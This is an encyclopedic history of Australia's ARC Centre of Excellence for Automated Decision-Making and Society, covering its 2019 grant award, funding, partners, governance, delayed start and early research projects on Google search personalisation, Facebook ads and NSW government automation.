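# The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society: founding and history since 2020

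## The bid and the award, 2018 to October 2019

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, or ADM+S, is an Australian research centre that studies how automated systems make or shape decisions, and how people can make those systems responsible, ethical and inclusive. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts it, and Julian Thomas, a professor of media and communication there, directs it. Its main grant runs from August 2020 to August 2027, according to its entry in the federal register of grants (GrantConnect, *Grant Award View*, 2019).

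Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems to make decisions or to shape the ones that people make. UNSW Sydney (2019) gave the example of a social media feed when it announced its part in the centre. Software picks the news articles in the feed, and the user chooses what to read from them. ADM software may follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, or it may use machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data. ADM is therefore a wider category than artificial intelligence (AI), and the Robodebt welfare scheme, the Australian case that did most to make ADM notorious, involved no AI.

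The Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds the centre, is the government agency that pays for university research through competitive grants. In their briefing for the federal parliament, *Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Bill 2023*, Prior and Brennan divide those grants into two programs. Discovery supports research by individuals and teams, including basic research. Linkage, which includes the ADM+S grant, supports researchers' work with businesses, community organisations and other outside bodies.

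A Centre of Excellence grant brings several universities and their outside partners together to work on one large problem. The Australian Research Council's *ARC Centres of Excellence* (2023) lists funding of $1 million to $5 million a year for up to seven years (all sums are in Australian dollars). The money goes to an organisation, so RMIT rather than Thomas holds the ADM+S grant. Applicants must also secure commitments from the host university, the other universities and the partners, either in cash or in kind (staff time, data or facilities), as Macquarie University explained in its notice to applicants. The Australian Research Council expects a centre to train doctoral students and early-career researchers, and to have some effect outside universities.

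### The selection round

Bids for centres starting in 2020 went through two stages, and the Australian Research Council's *Selection Report* gives the dates and figures for both. The ARC received 93 expressions of interest, the short first-stage applications, between 23 May and 4 July 2018. An 18-member Selection Advisory Committee assessed them, drawing on 258 reports from independent assessors and the applicants' comments on those reports. The quality and innovation of the research program counted for 70 per cent of the assessment and the investigators for 30 per cent. The committee invited 20 teams to the second stage.

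Full applications opened on 10 October 2018 and closed on 19 December. The committee, by then 15 people, had 67 outside reports on the 20 bids. Its members read the applicants' responses, interviewed them, ranked the bids and recommended budgets, while a separate committee advised on eligibility. Research program and investigators, which had counted for more at the shortlisting stage, fell to 20 per cent each. The other 60 per cent was split equally among institutional support; governance, leadership and mentoring; and outcomes and linkages.

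The committee advised the Minister for Education, who made the decision. Nine centres received funding, the same number that the committee had recommended. Prior and Brennan note that the Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi introduced a bill in 2018 to protect research from political interference and has argued for ending the minister's discretion over grants. The minister has nonetheless kept that discretion for this scheme. A reform of the ARC came into force on 1 July 2024, according to the Department of Education's *Review of the Australian Research Council Act 2001*. Under the bill that led to it, a new board would approve most grants, but the minister would still approve Centres of Excellence.

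GrantConnect gives 29 November 2019 as the date of the minister's approval for ADM+S, seven weeks after the public announcement. This is probably the date of the formal paperwork, since a minister would be unlikely to announce a centre he had not yet agreed to fund.

The ARC put the success rate for the round at 45 per cent, or nine out of 20. Just under 10 per cent of the expressions of interest succeeded. RMIT entered one bid and won a centre. No other university that entered a single expression of interest got past the first stage. The University of Melbourne entered 15, had six shortlisted and won one centre.

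### A humanities bid

Five discipline panels divided the 93 bids among them. The ARC did not state which panel each of the nine winning centres came from, but their titles and the number of awards per panel leave little doubt.

| Panel | Expressions of interest | Invited to apply | Funded | Winners that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Sciences and Biotechnology | 24 | 4 | 2 | Plant Success in Nature and Agriculture; Synthetic Biology |
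| Engineering, Information and Computing Sciences | 18 | 2 | 2 | Eco-Efficient Beneficiation of Minerals; Transformative Meta-Optical Systems |
| Mathematics, Physics, Chemistry and Earth Sciences | 22 | 5 | 2 | Dark Matter Particle Physics; Innovations in Peptide and Protein Science |
| Social, Behavioural and Economics Sciences | 20 | 6 | 2 | Digital Child; Children and Families over the Life Course |
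| Humanities and Creative Arts | 9 | 3 | 1 | ADM+S |

The single humanities award must be ADM+S, because the other eight centres can be matched to other categories. The funding figures also support this. The Australian Research Council allocated $31,783,576 to ADM+S, and its breakdown by field of research lists exactly that sum beside "Language, Communication and Culture", where ADM+S was the only full application. The same sum appears beside Health in the breakdown by national research priority. GrantConnect lists the grant under humanities, arts and social sciences.

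The bid won as a study of communication and culture, so the common description of ADM+S as an AI centre seems loose. RMIT's bid was not one of the two that the computing panel shortlisted, both of which won, and none of the 20 full applications was classified under a computing field. These categories are limited evidence, because the breakdowns count each application once, under one field, however mixed its team. The purpose that RMIT registered for the grant combines "social and technological disciplines" and mentions machine learning and blockchains (shared digital ledgers) by name. Computing was therefore part of the plan, but the project's main questions concerned society.

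The choice of Health is harder to explain. Health was one of the four sectors the centre planned to work in, along with news and media, transport, and social services, but Transport was also available as a national priority. None of the priorities in the ARC's count covers media or welfare, so a team focused mainly on media research had to choose a priority less central to its work or choose none, as five of the 20 applicants apparently did.

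### The people behind the bid

Thomas came to automation from the history of media. He studied history at the Australian National University and in the early 2000s worked on several ARC projects about media regulation, according to the Australian Research Council's *Social Sciences Week* profile of him. The projects examined how a country could keep the social aims of its broadcasting and telephone policy, such as services for as many people as possible, while those industries changed. Thomas helped to build Australian Policy Online, later the Analysis & Policy Observatory, an open archive of policy research. He told the ARC that new technologies are often used heavily in media before they spread to other parts of the economy. If so, a background in media research is relevant to leading a centre on automated decisions.

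He directed the Swinburne Institute for Social Research from 2005 to 2016 and, according to ADM+S's *Prof Julian Thomas*, has led the team behind the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, a measure of Australians' access to digital technology, since 2015. He then moved to RMIT to direct its Social Change platform, one of several internal programs that connect researchers from different parts of the university. Thomas gives these platforms much of the credit for the bid. In RMIT University's *Julian Thomas*, he recalls that they put him in touch with colleagues who could develop a research program around AI and ethical automation, and with others who worked on blockchains. By his account, the centre grew out of a series of conversations rather than a single large grant. RMIT published this account to promote the platforms, so it may be generous to them, but it is also the most direct explanation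 Thomas has given of how a media researcher assembled a bid with a technical side.

Jean Burgess, a professor of digital media at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), became Associate Director. She had founded QUT's Digital Media Research Centre and directed it from 2015 to 2020. QUT stated in October 2019 that the new centre drew on that group's research into the social implications of digital communication. Four more of the group's members joined the team: Axel Bruns and Nicolas Suzor as chief investigators, and Daniel Angus and Timothy Graham as associate investigators. A profile of Thomas in The Conversation, a news site for academic writers, dates from his years at RMIT before ADM+S began. It lists him as a member of the Digital Media Research Centre's advisory board and of the ARC's College of Experts, the researchers who guide the agency's peer review of applications.

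Both leaders had also held posts in an earlier centre under the same scheme, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Creative Industries and Innovation, which QUT had hosted from 2005. Burgess was its Deputy Director from 2011 to 2014, according to ADM+S's *Jean Burgess*. Thomas convened its node at Swinburne, according to an old staff profile preserved in ELMCIP's *Julian Thomas*, an entry in a database of electronic literature. Both therefore had experience of running a centre across several universities when they entered a competition that gave governance and leadership a fifth of the final assessment. The evidence does not support a closer link between the two centres. ADM+S had a different host, a new grant and a different subject, and neither biography presents it as the older centre's successor.

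Team members from other universities came from much the same disciplines. Deborah Lupton of UNSW Sydney, who researches the social side of health, was to lead the work on people and on the health sector. Her UNSW colleague Leanne Dowse, a professor of disability studies, was to co-lead the work on social services. Monash University's *Monash researchers to explore automated decision-making technologies in new ARC centre* named Sarah Pink, director of the university's Emerging Technologies Research Lab, as leader on transport, and the media scholar Mark Andrejevic as co-leader of the research on data. Pink expected the seven years of funding to let the team build long-term collaborations across disciplines and with partners.

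### Robodebt

By 2019 Australians had a prominent example of ADM gone wrong. Robodebt was the popular name for a federal scheme to find and recover welfare overpayments. It matched fortnightly payment records from Centrelink, the welfare agency, with annual income figures from the tax office, as Pursuit's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* describes. The system spread a year's earnings evenly over every fortnight and sent automatic debt notices wherever the result suggested an overpayment. If a woman earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no other income, averaging would assign her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She would then appear to owe money for the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing and was fully entitled to her payments.

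The Federal Court declared in 2019 that debt notices issued in this way were not valid. It later emerged that the Commonwealth had unlawfully raised $1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people and recovered $751 million of that, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*. Robodebt relied on data-matching alone, without the people who had previously checked the results.

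Robodebt did not require AI. In *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, Bushell-Embling (2023) quotes Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, as saying that the scheme applied an ordinary human decision at very large scale. Before the ARC opened its round, Carney (2018) had mistakenly given Robodebt as an example of automation through machine learning. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, later became an associate investigator of ADM+S.

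Before the 2019 federal election, the Labor opposition promised a $4 million AI centre in Melbourne to help prevent a repeat of robodebt, with a quarter of the money coming from the Victorian government, according to SBS's *Labor's AI centre to prevent 'robodebt'*. Labor lost the election. The proposal was unrelated to ADM+S, which was by then well into the ARC's process, but the two are easy to confuse because they share a city and the phrase "centre of excellence".

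The evidence fits a team with Robodebt in mind, but it does not establish that the scheme prompted the RMIT bid. The strongest link from the time is that in October 2019 UNSW Sydney named Robodebt, alongside news feeds and investment algorithms, as an example of the technology that the centre would study. Social services were also among the four sectors from the start, and the registered purpose of the grant includes a warning that ADM "risks serious failures". Some of the centre's researchers had worked on technology in welfare since long before Robodebt. By the time of a Robodebt event that ADM+S (2023) advertised, Paul Henman of the University of Queensland, a chief investigator, had studied governments' use of technology in welfare for about 30 years.

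### The announcement

The government announced the results of the round one or two at a time between 28 August and 25 October 2019. ADM+S was sixth of the nine centres on the Australian Research Council's list, which dates its announcement to 9 October. Dan Tehan, the Minister for Education, announced the centre jointly with Karen Andrews, the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, and promised $31.8 million. The universities and partners would add their own contributions.

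*Improving automated decision making*, by Andrews and Tehan, defined ADM as a process in which machines decide "without human involvement". Its examples were self-driving cars and algorithms for medical diagnoses and business decisions. The centre's researchers went on to treat ADM more broadly, and some of the work already planned did not fit the ministers' definition well. Lupton, for example, intended to study how patients and healthcare providers understand such systems and fit them into their daily lives, which assumes that people remain involved. Robodebt, the government's own scheme, would have fitted the definition fairly well, but neither minister mentioned it.

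Tehan justified the funding by saying that the technology could make industry and public services much more efficient, and that it was "prudent" to look into reducing any risks. Andrews predicted that the investment would create Australian jobs. Thomas also spoke of enormous benefits, including better mobility and better responses to humanitarian emergencies. But in his statement for RMIT University, he said that the risks to privacy, security and people's welfare "as citizens and consumers" were already substantial, and that there was an urgent need to understand them.

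## Universities, partners, money and the delayed start, 2019 to 2021

RMIT received $31,783,576 for ADM+S, an average of about $4.5 million a year over seven years. It was the smallest of the nine grants in its round. The next smallest, for the centre on children and families, was about $350,000 larger, and five other centres got $35 million each, the most the scheme allows over seven years. The Australian Research Council did not report how much each team had asked for, so the ranking is a poor guide to how highly the selection committee rated the bid.

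### The $71.1 million

Some of the 2019 announcements led with a figure much larger than the grant. UNSW, for example, described a "$71.1 million" centre. The exact total, $71,128,210, combines the grant with the $39,344,634 that the participating organisations pledged over the centre's life. These were RMIT, the other Australian universities and the partner organisations, meaning the companies, public bodies, charities and overseas universities that formally joined the grant.

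The total includes pledges of what Andrews and Tehan called "cash and in-kind support", so not all of it is money the centre can spend. For example, if a university lets a professor who earns $200,000 a year spend two days a week on the centre's work, it can count $80,000 a year as an in-kind contribution, but the centre receives no extra money.

The ARC published the split between cash and in-kind support for the partner organisations of all nine centres together, but not for ADM+S alone. The 154 partners pledged $151.2 million, of which $11.5 million, or less than 8 per cent, was cash. Overseas universities pledged $59.8 million, including only $252,000 in cash. Australian companies and non-profit bodies pledged a larger share in cash, roughly 30 and 38 per cent respectively.

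Australian universities made about two-thirds of all the pledges in the round and partners made 34 per cent, according to the Australian Research Council's (ARC) totals. The ARC's commentary puts the partners' share at 40 per cent, which does not match those totals. If ADM+S followed the average, its universities pledged about $26 million and its partners about $13 million, with perhaps $1 million of the partners' share in cash. These estimates are rough because centres differed a good deal and the ARC did not say how much of the universities' share was cash.

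ADM+S attracted more in pledges than might be expected from the size of its grant. Its $39.3 million in pledges was the fifth largest total among the nine centres, which ranged from $27.9 million for the minerals centre to $90.4 million for the dark matter physics centre.

Some accounts soon omitted the distinction between cash and other support. The Hans-Bredow-Institut, a German media research institute that joined as a partner, described the centre as "funded with a total of 71.1 million Australian dollars" in *Cooperation with the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*. Two years later, a news item on the centre's own website, *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence* (Dela Cruz, 2021), described the funding as "grants of up to $71 million over 7 years", although the ARC's grant was less than half of that.

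The federal grant register lists the grant once without tax and once with it, which has caused a different misunderstanding, that the grant grew. The main entry, the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), gives a value of $31,783,576. A variation from 27 July 2021, the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2021), gives $34,961,933.60, exactly 1.1 times as much. Australia's goods and services tax (GST) is 10 per cent, and the register labels its values "GST inclusive where applicable", so the extra $3,178,357.60 is tax and did not pay for research.

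The main entry still gives the lower figure, although it lists the July variation and a later one from 14 October 2021. The Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child* (2021), a variation the agency published that same day for another centre from the round, also gives the original grant without tax. The agency probably went back to reporting values without tax that month.

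### Eight universities become nine

Each Australian university in the centre hosts a node, a local group of its staff and students. In October 2019 the ministers announced that RMIT would work with seven other Australian universities, and Monash University accordingly counted eight in all. The centre's first annual report counted nine, as Dela Cruz (2021), in *2020 Annual Report Published*, noted the following May. The nine were:

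- in Victoria, RMIT, Monash University, Swinburne University of Technology and the University of Melbourne;
- in New South Wales, UNSW Sydney, the University of Sydney and Western Sydney University;
- in Queensland, QUT and the University of Queensland.

Western Sydney University is the most likely newcomer. Heather Horst, an anthropologist who studies digital media, was a professor at the University of Sydney until she moved to Western Sydney on 3 February 2020 to direct its Institute for Culture and Society, according to Western Sydney's *ICS Welcomes New Director, Professor Heather Horst*. She then became chief investigator of a node there, while the University of Sydney kept its own. If Horst was already on the team when it won the grant, her move would have raised the number of universities from eight to nine.

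The University of Melbourne could also be the late arrival. RMIT University's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* mentions eight other universities but displays only seven logos, including Western Sydney's but not Melbourne's. The 2019 announcement also gave the number as seven, so the logos could preserve the original list. The University of Melbourne's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* confirms that it has a node. But if Melbourne joined late, Western Sydney must have been in the bid before its node's leader worked there. An oversight on the web page seems a simpler explanation for the missing logo. None of the 2019 announcements from the government, RMIT's fellow universities or the Hans-Bredow-Institut named all eight, so it remains unclear which university joined late.

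Western Sydney University's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S)* lists Horst along with an associate investigator, a research fellow, two doctoral students and a project officer at the university's node. They set out to study how automated systems enter the lives of communities overseas and of "non-dominant communities" in Australia, with attention to privacy and who holds power. The university's project register, *Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, records the node's funding as coming "via RMIT" and names both the ARC and Western Sydney as funders. RMIT received the grant and passed on shares of it, and the other universities added their own support.

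### The founding partners

The ministers spoke of 22 academic and industry partners from Australia, Europe, Asia and America. Dela Cruz gives the annual report's count for 2020 as eight international university partners and 14 industry partners, also 22 in total. The number of partners seems to have stayed the same between the award and the end of the first year, while the number of Australian universities rose by one.

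"Industry" must have been a loose label, since the partners named in the 2019 announcements included the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster, and the Australian Red Cross, a charity, as well as Google Australia and the carmaker Volvo. The Hans-Bredow-Institut, a research institute in Hamburg, presumably counted as one of the eight universities.

The Hans-Bredow-Institut's director, Wolfgang Schulz, would study the regulatory effects of automated decision-making, including how governments and other bodies use such systems and how the law can regulate them. According to the institute, he would bring a European view to the centre's research on institutions and work with Axel Bruns of QUT on regulation in media and communications. The institute was mainly contributing an expert's time, which is a typical form of in-kind support.

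The announcements gave no comparable detail for Google, Volvo, the ABC or the Red Cross. Of the centre's chosen sectors, the ABC fits news and media, Volvo fits transport, and the Red Cross fits social services. The Red Cross also fits the humanitarian emergencies that Thomas had mentioned. Such partners could offer data, staff or a place to test ideas, but the public record of the award does not include what each had agreed to provide in 2019.

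Google's place on the list was more delicate, because the centre also intended to study companies like it. When QUT announced the award, Jean Burgess's examples of the risks of automation included its role in "deciding what news we see" and in how social media platforms manage people's behaviour. Both examples apply to Google, which ranks news and owns YouTube. There is no sign that the company shaped the research agenda, and the centre's governing rules give partners little formal say in it.

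### The late start

The grant was due to run from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2026. The Australian Research Council's register now lists the term as 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027. Both dates moved by nearly eight months, so the centre kept its full seven years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2019 | Ministers announce the award |
| 29 November 2019 | Formal approval, according to the grant register |
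| 1 January 2020 | Original start of the grant |
| 27 August 2020 | Revised start of the grant |
| 7 December 2021 | Official launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Original end of the grant |
| 26 August 2027 | Revised end of the grant |

The register gives no reason for the change. COVID-19, which reached Australia in the first months of 2020, is the obvious possible cause, but the centre has not attributed the late start to it. In its summary of the 2020 annual report, ADM+S wrote that it had set up its governance and its nine nodes "despite the disruptions of COVID-19", which describes working conditions but does not explain why the grant began in August.

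The original date would have been hard to meet in any case. The ARC published the grant on 5 December 2019, less than four weeks before the nominal start, which fell in the Australian summer holidays. The centre also had to hire staff and agree on a contract among its members, the Participants Agreement. Negotiating terms with eight or nine universities and 22 partners on several continents could take months, but this is a guess at the cause of the delay, because no public document dates the agreement.

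Other centres in the round also started late. The Digital Child centre, whose grant was approved on the same day as ADM+S's, did not begin until 12 February 2021, according to the Australian Research Council. The late start of ADM+S is therefore not evidence of a problem specific to RMIT. COVID-19 could still have contributed to the delay, because the pandemic would have affected both centres.

Western Sydney's project register gives a third set of dates, 11 May 2020 to 10 May 2027. This period is also exactly seven years, so the dates may reflect an intermediate plan to start in May. Equally, 11 May may be when the university opened its own file.

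In 2026 the ADM+S home page still described the centre as funded by the ARC "from 2020 to 2026", which was correct only under the original term. ADM+S also counts 117 publications for 2020, although its grant covered only the last four months of that year. Academic work usually takes longer than that to complete and publish, so much of this research must have begun before the centre did.

### Who ran the centre

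Thomas and Burgess, the director and associate director, had held their posts since the award. Nick Walsh, the chief operating officer, was based at RMIT and took charge of operations, planning and business development. According to ADM+S's *Nick Walsh*, he had previously managed the Crawford School of Public Policy at the Australian National University and worked in the prime minister's department and in arts administration.

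An Executive Committee makes the main decisions. Its terms of reference (ADM+S, 2026) are dated 24 September 2020, four weeks after the grant began. The centre updated them in April 2025, so some details may have been added since 2020. Under the current text, the committee decides how to divide the grant each year, approves the operating plan and individual projects, and admits new members and participants. It also reviews each of the four Research Programs (Data, Machines, Institutions and People) once a year.

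The membership rules spread control beyond RMIT, which holds the grant. The director chairs the committee with the associate director as co-chair, but every Australian university in the centre has at least one investigator on it. Research students and early-career researchers each have a representative. The committee must meet at least six times a year and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, the director can call a vote. A simple majority decides, and the director has the casting vote in a tie. RMIT's investigators cannot outvote the other eight universities if those universities vote together.

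Partners have much less weight. The terms of reference reserve one place for a representative of the partner investigators, the researchers and staff who take part on the partners' behalf. That place may not always have been filled. The current membership list in ADM+S's *Executive Committee* identifies 16 people by role, none of them as the partners' representative.

Four smaller committees advise the executive. According to ADM+S's *Governance Overview*, they deal with editorial matters, equity and diversity, research training, and research infrastructure.

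The International Advisory Board has a chair, up to six outside members and up to two members from the centre's leadership. Its terms of reference, also published by ADM+S (2026), date from 4 November 2020 and were updated in April 2025. The board meets twice a year, comments on strategy, looks for new partners and sources of funding, and oversees the centre's work on diversity, including its capacity for Indigenous research. It endorses the strategic and operating plans, but the executive approves the operating plan and allocates the centre's money.

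The director chooses the board's chair, and the other members serve renewable one-year terms, so the board is not set up to be an independent check on the director. The ARC, which funds the centre and reviews it midway through the grant, is a stronger outside check.

The first annual reports name Deena Shiff, who came from business rather than academic research, as chair of the board. ADM+S's *Deena Shiff* describes her partnership in a law firm and senior posts at Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, where she set up a venture capital arm in 2011. She has also chaired BAI Communications, a communications infrastructure company, and the government's broadband advisory council. Her directorships include Appen, which supplies data for training AI systems, and Pro Medicus, which makes medical imaging software. She therefore knew the industries that build and buy automated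 systems, and had a commercial interest in some of them.

### The launch

The centre officially launched on 7 December 2021, more than 15 months after its revised start. The main event was at RMIT in Melbourne, where Dionne Higgins, the interim vice-chancellor, cut a ribbon. Guests also gathered at the University of Sydney and at QUT in Brisbane, and others watched online. Dela Cruz reported that Sue Thomas, the chief executive of the ARC, praised the centre for assembling a team from "across social and technological disciplines".

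By then the centre had been working for some time. *2021 Annual Report Published* (Dela Cruz, 2022) called 2021 its first full year of activity and listed recruitment, the first research projects and the opening of physical hubs at the universities among the year's results. *Directors' End of Year Message 2021* (Thomas and Burgess, 2021), published ten days after the launch, counted more than 175 members, 57 research students and 40 projects. It also counted 33 partner organisations, compared with the 22 that the ministers had announced.

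## The original mission and the first research phase, 2020 to 2023

The government funded ADM+S to create the knowledge and strategies needed for responsible, ethical and inclusive ADM. The purpose statement on GrantConnect mentions both the risk of serious failures and the technology's "great potential". The expected benefits are lower risks and better outcomes in news and media, transport, social services and health, but the statement gives no way to measure either.

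ADM+S lists four objectives: to build an integrated understanding of automated decision-making, to formulate policy and practice for governments, industry and non-profit bodies, to inform public debate, and to train researchers and practitioners. Its *Annual Report 2023* reports 193 publications, 16 submissions to major inquiries and 51 briefings for government, industry and community groups that year. These totals measure the centre's activity but don't show whether automated decisions improved.

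The mission stated in the same report went a little further than the grant. The centre was to connect universities with industry, government and the community sector to "develop" responsible, ethical and inclusive systems. Its most prominent early projects, however, examined systems that other organisations had built.

The centre defines its three key words as follows:

- "Responsible" means that those deciding are "informed and alive to" the social consequences.
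- "Ethical" means that "clearly defined rules and principles" govern the decision.
- "Inclusive" means that the public is involved and that society benefits broadly.

Real systems would be hard to test against these definitions. Robodebt, for instance, followed a very clear but unlawful rule. The word "principles" may be meant to exclude such a case, but the definition does not name any principles. To test "informed", an auditor could check whether an agency had studied a system's likely effects before using it. Being "alive to" consequences is vaguer, and the definition sets no limit on acceptable harm. Inclusiveness combines two conditions, and a system could meet only one of them if an agency consulted widely but the system then helped very few people.

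The centre presents the definitions as values to guide its own work, and few organisations write their values as audit criteria. But it also wants to demonstrate that systems with these qualities are "both possible and necessary". To do that, it would need a way to recognise such systems.

### Data, machines, institutions and people

The centre arranged its research as a grid of four Research Programs, which study the parts of an automated system, and four Focus Areas, which apply that research in particular sectors.

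The Data program examines how organisations collect, sort, store and use data. The Machines program studies how designers should build values such as fairness, explanation and accountability into a system. The Institutions program covers laws, courts, markets, contracts and technical standards. The People program draws on anthropology, sociology and media studies to examine those who make, operate and live with automated systems, and how social inequality affects design and use. Deena Shiff, chair of the advisory board, said in 2021 that automation increasingly required an understanding of the "complex interactions" among the four, as Dela Cruz reported.

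An invented welfare case shows why the interactions matter. A woman on a part-payment tells the welfare agency that she earned $600 in a fortnight. Her employer's payroll record gives $900 because its pay period overlaps two of the agency's fortnights, which is a problem with the data. The machine then applies a rule that cuts the payment whenever the two figures differ by more than $100. The institutions include the law that defines her income, the official with authority to reduce her payment and the tribunal that can hear an appeal. The people include the woman, who may not see an online notice in time, and a caseworker, who may not feel able to overrule the computer. Better software would not help much if the payroll periods still did not match, and a right of appeal is of little use to someone who never learns of the decision.

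ADM+S says it chose these sectors because the use of decision-making technology in them was already widespread and well documented, because they matched national research priorities, and because governments and communities had long pooled resources in them to manage major social risks. Public health and welfare systems exist partly to protect people from harm, so an untested technology can weaken that protection. The centre also notes that new technology is frequently tested in social services, whose users are often among the most disadvantaged.

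The transport sector became "mobilities", which by 2023 also covered energy and migration. The annual report for that year lists 48 projects, on subjects as varied as credit in India, sex technology and the ecological effects of data centres. In one, researchers worked with Brimbank City Council in Melbourne on rules for cameras that the council had mounted on garbage trucks to check roadside signs and bus shelters. In another, researchers interviewed 17 Australian journalists and found that the pandemic had made newsrooms more familiar with data journalism but had not sped up more complex automation. None of the 48 titles mentions blockchains, although the grant's purpose statement does.

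### The Australian Search Experience

Many people fear that Google, by tailoring results to each user's interests, may put them in "filter bubbles", each with a different picture of the world. The search project set out to discover whether personalised search could create such bubbles or promote misinformation (ADM+S, 2021).

Only Google fully knows how its search engine works, so the researchers studied it from outside. From late July 2021, volunteers installed a browser plugin that sent preset queries to Google Search, Google News, Google Video and YouTube several times a day. *The Australian Search Experience to analyse over 350 million search results* (Nickels, 2022) reports that the plugin ran in Chrome, Edge and Firefox and covered 48 topics, from COVID vaccines to voting in the federal election. Because every volunteer's browser sent the same queries, differences in the results could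 point to personalisation. The method came from AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy organisation, which had run a similar study around Germany's 2017 election and found little personalisation.

Bruns, Angus and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results*, took the first page of Google Search results from each volunteer and scored the similarity between every pair of volunteers for each query and day. A score of 1 meant the same links in the same order, and 0 meant entirely different results. Results for "Scott Morrison", then the prime minister, averaged 0.91 in October 2021. Across the searches, more than two-thirds of the daily comparisons averaged above 0.90.

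Most of the variation had ordinary causes. Scores for Morrison dipped on 15 October, when news of a press conference appeared in an otherwise static list of links. They dipped again from 23 October, when Google temporarily showed fewer standard links to make room for information boxes. Some results depended on location, so a search for "vaccine" brought up nearby vaccination centres. The team concluded that Google could personalise results but mostly chose not to.

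The size of the dataset is less certain than the finding. ADM+S's *The Australian Search Experience* reports more than 350 million search results from over 1,000 participants in 12 months, while Bruns and colleagues report nearly 42 million from nearly 1,000 participants in ten months. *Google's hidden search algorithms are being investigated by researchers* (Purtill, 2021) reports that the project had already collected more than 40 million results by early August 2021, so the two totals probably count different things. The later paper by Bruns and colleagues may cover only part of the data, but it does not explain the difference.

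The choice of queries is a more serious limit. The plugin's searches went into the volunteers' own search histories, so the team avoided controversial subjects such as COVID conspiracy theories. The study therefore shows that people who type the same generic words get much the same results, but not what happens when one person asks "are vaccines harmful?" and another asks how often to get vaccinated. Bruns and colleagues acknowledge this, and a second phase from 2024 was designed to vary the wording. They nonetheless call the filter-bubble thesis "thoroughly disproven", which is a strong claim to base on generic searches, although studies by other teams support them.

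According to ADM+S, the national competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, drew on the project's findings in a report on digital platforms.

### Google as partner and subject

Google Australia was a partner organisation of the centre when the search study began. Axel Bruns, who led the study, told Purtill that Google was being kept "very much at arm's length from this particular project". The article contains no details of what that involved. The project's page lists AlgorithmWatch and the University of Twente in the Netherlands as partners, but not Google.

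Google had little opportunity to interfere with the study, because the researchers collected the data from volunteers' browsers and did not have to ask the company for any. Among the early findings, Bruns was more surprised by how heavily Google curated its results for COVID and vaccines than by the lack of personalisation. He thought the curation served a worthy purpose, since it reduced misinformation, but he criticised the company for revealing very little about which topics it curated and who chose them. Google replied that it had offered special features on subjects such as health and elections for years, and had worked with health authorities during the pandemic.

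In its 2023 annual report, ADM+S wrote that the project had contributed to "the elevation of trust" in the recommender systems of major search engines. The entry offers no survey or other measure of trust to support this. It is also an odd achievement for an independent study to advertise when a partner owns the largest search engine, even if the underlying finding is sound and other teams have reached it too.

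ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* still lists Google Australia as a partner and reports that two centre researchers, Danula Hettiachchi and Kacper Sokol, won a Google award for work on AI explanations. Neither is on the search project's list of researchers. Meta, which owns Facebook, also funded people affiliated with the centre for a 2023 study of fact-checkers who work with Meta. At the time, other ADM+S researchers were investigating Facebook's advertisements.

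### The Australian Ad Observatory

The centre formally launched the Australian Ad Observatory at its *News and Media Symposium* on 6 October 2021. The project asked volunteers to share the targeted ads they saw on Facebook. These ads, which researchers call "dark ads", may reach only the people an advertiser has selected and can vanish once those people have scrolled past.

Volunteers installed a desktop browser extension that copied sponsored posts from their Facebook feeds. The team had refined a tool from New York University, another of the centre's partners. Unlike the search plugin, which ran its own queries, the extension recorded what Facebook showed during normal use, so it could pick up targeting that a standard query would miss.

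By the end of 2023, more than 1,900 people had taken part and supplied over 700,000 sightings of more than 300,000 different ads. *ADM+S researchers to reveal findings* (Nickels, 2024) described the collection as the most extensive known collection of targeted Facebook ads in Australia. It contained unlawful scams and potentially unlawful gambling ads, and showed worrying patterns in the promotion of alcohol and unhealthy food. The ABC, also a partner, used the project for stories on illegal gambling, scams and misleading environmental claims.

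In March 2023, the team and a separate ARC project produced a report on alcohol advertising. It covered 39,820 distinct ads on Meta's platforms from 351 producers, retailers and venues. Many of the retailers' ads carried a "Shop Now" button, which the researchers considered a particular problem because a person could go from seeing an ad for an addictive product to buying it in a few taps.

The Observatory recorded which volunteers saw an ad, but researchers had to infer why Facebook showed it to them. The volunteers were unlikely to be typical Facebook users because they had to be willing to install research software, and the Observatory did not capture what they saw on their phones. Its data can therefore establish that a harmful ad was in circulation, but they are weaker evidence of how many Australians saw it. For the next phase, the team planned a mobile app and targeted recruitment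 of groups such as younger, older and Indigenous Australians.

### Automated decisions in New South Wales

The third project examined government use of automation. The New South Wales (NSW) Ombudsman, an independent watchdog over the state's public bodies, had warned in a report that the public could not see where agencies were using automation. State bodies and local councils had no specific duty to disclose it. The Ombudsman paid an ADM+S team to find out where they were using it, and the researchers remained responsible for the analysis.

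*Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) covered any system that fully or partly automated an administrative decision affecting people, with or without AI. This included tools that only recommended an outcome or guided an official through the steps, but not clinical decisions or purely internal processes. The team surveyed public servants, searched official websites, annual reports and purchasing records, and interviewed people for five case studies.

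| | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 206 | 128 |
| Responded | 77 | 35 |
| Reported using or planning ADM | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |

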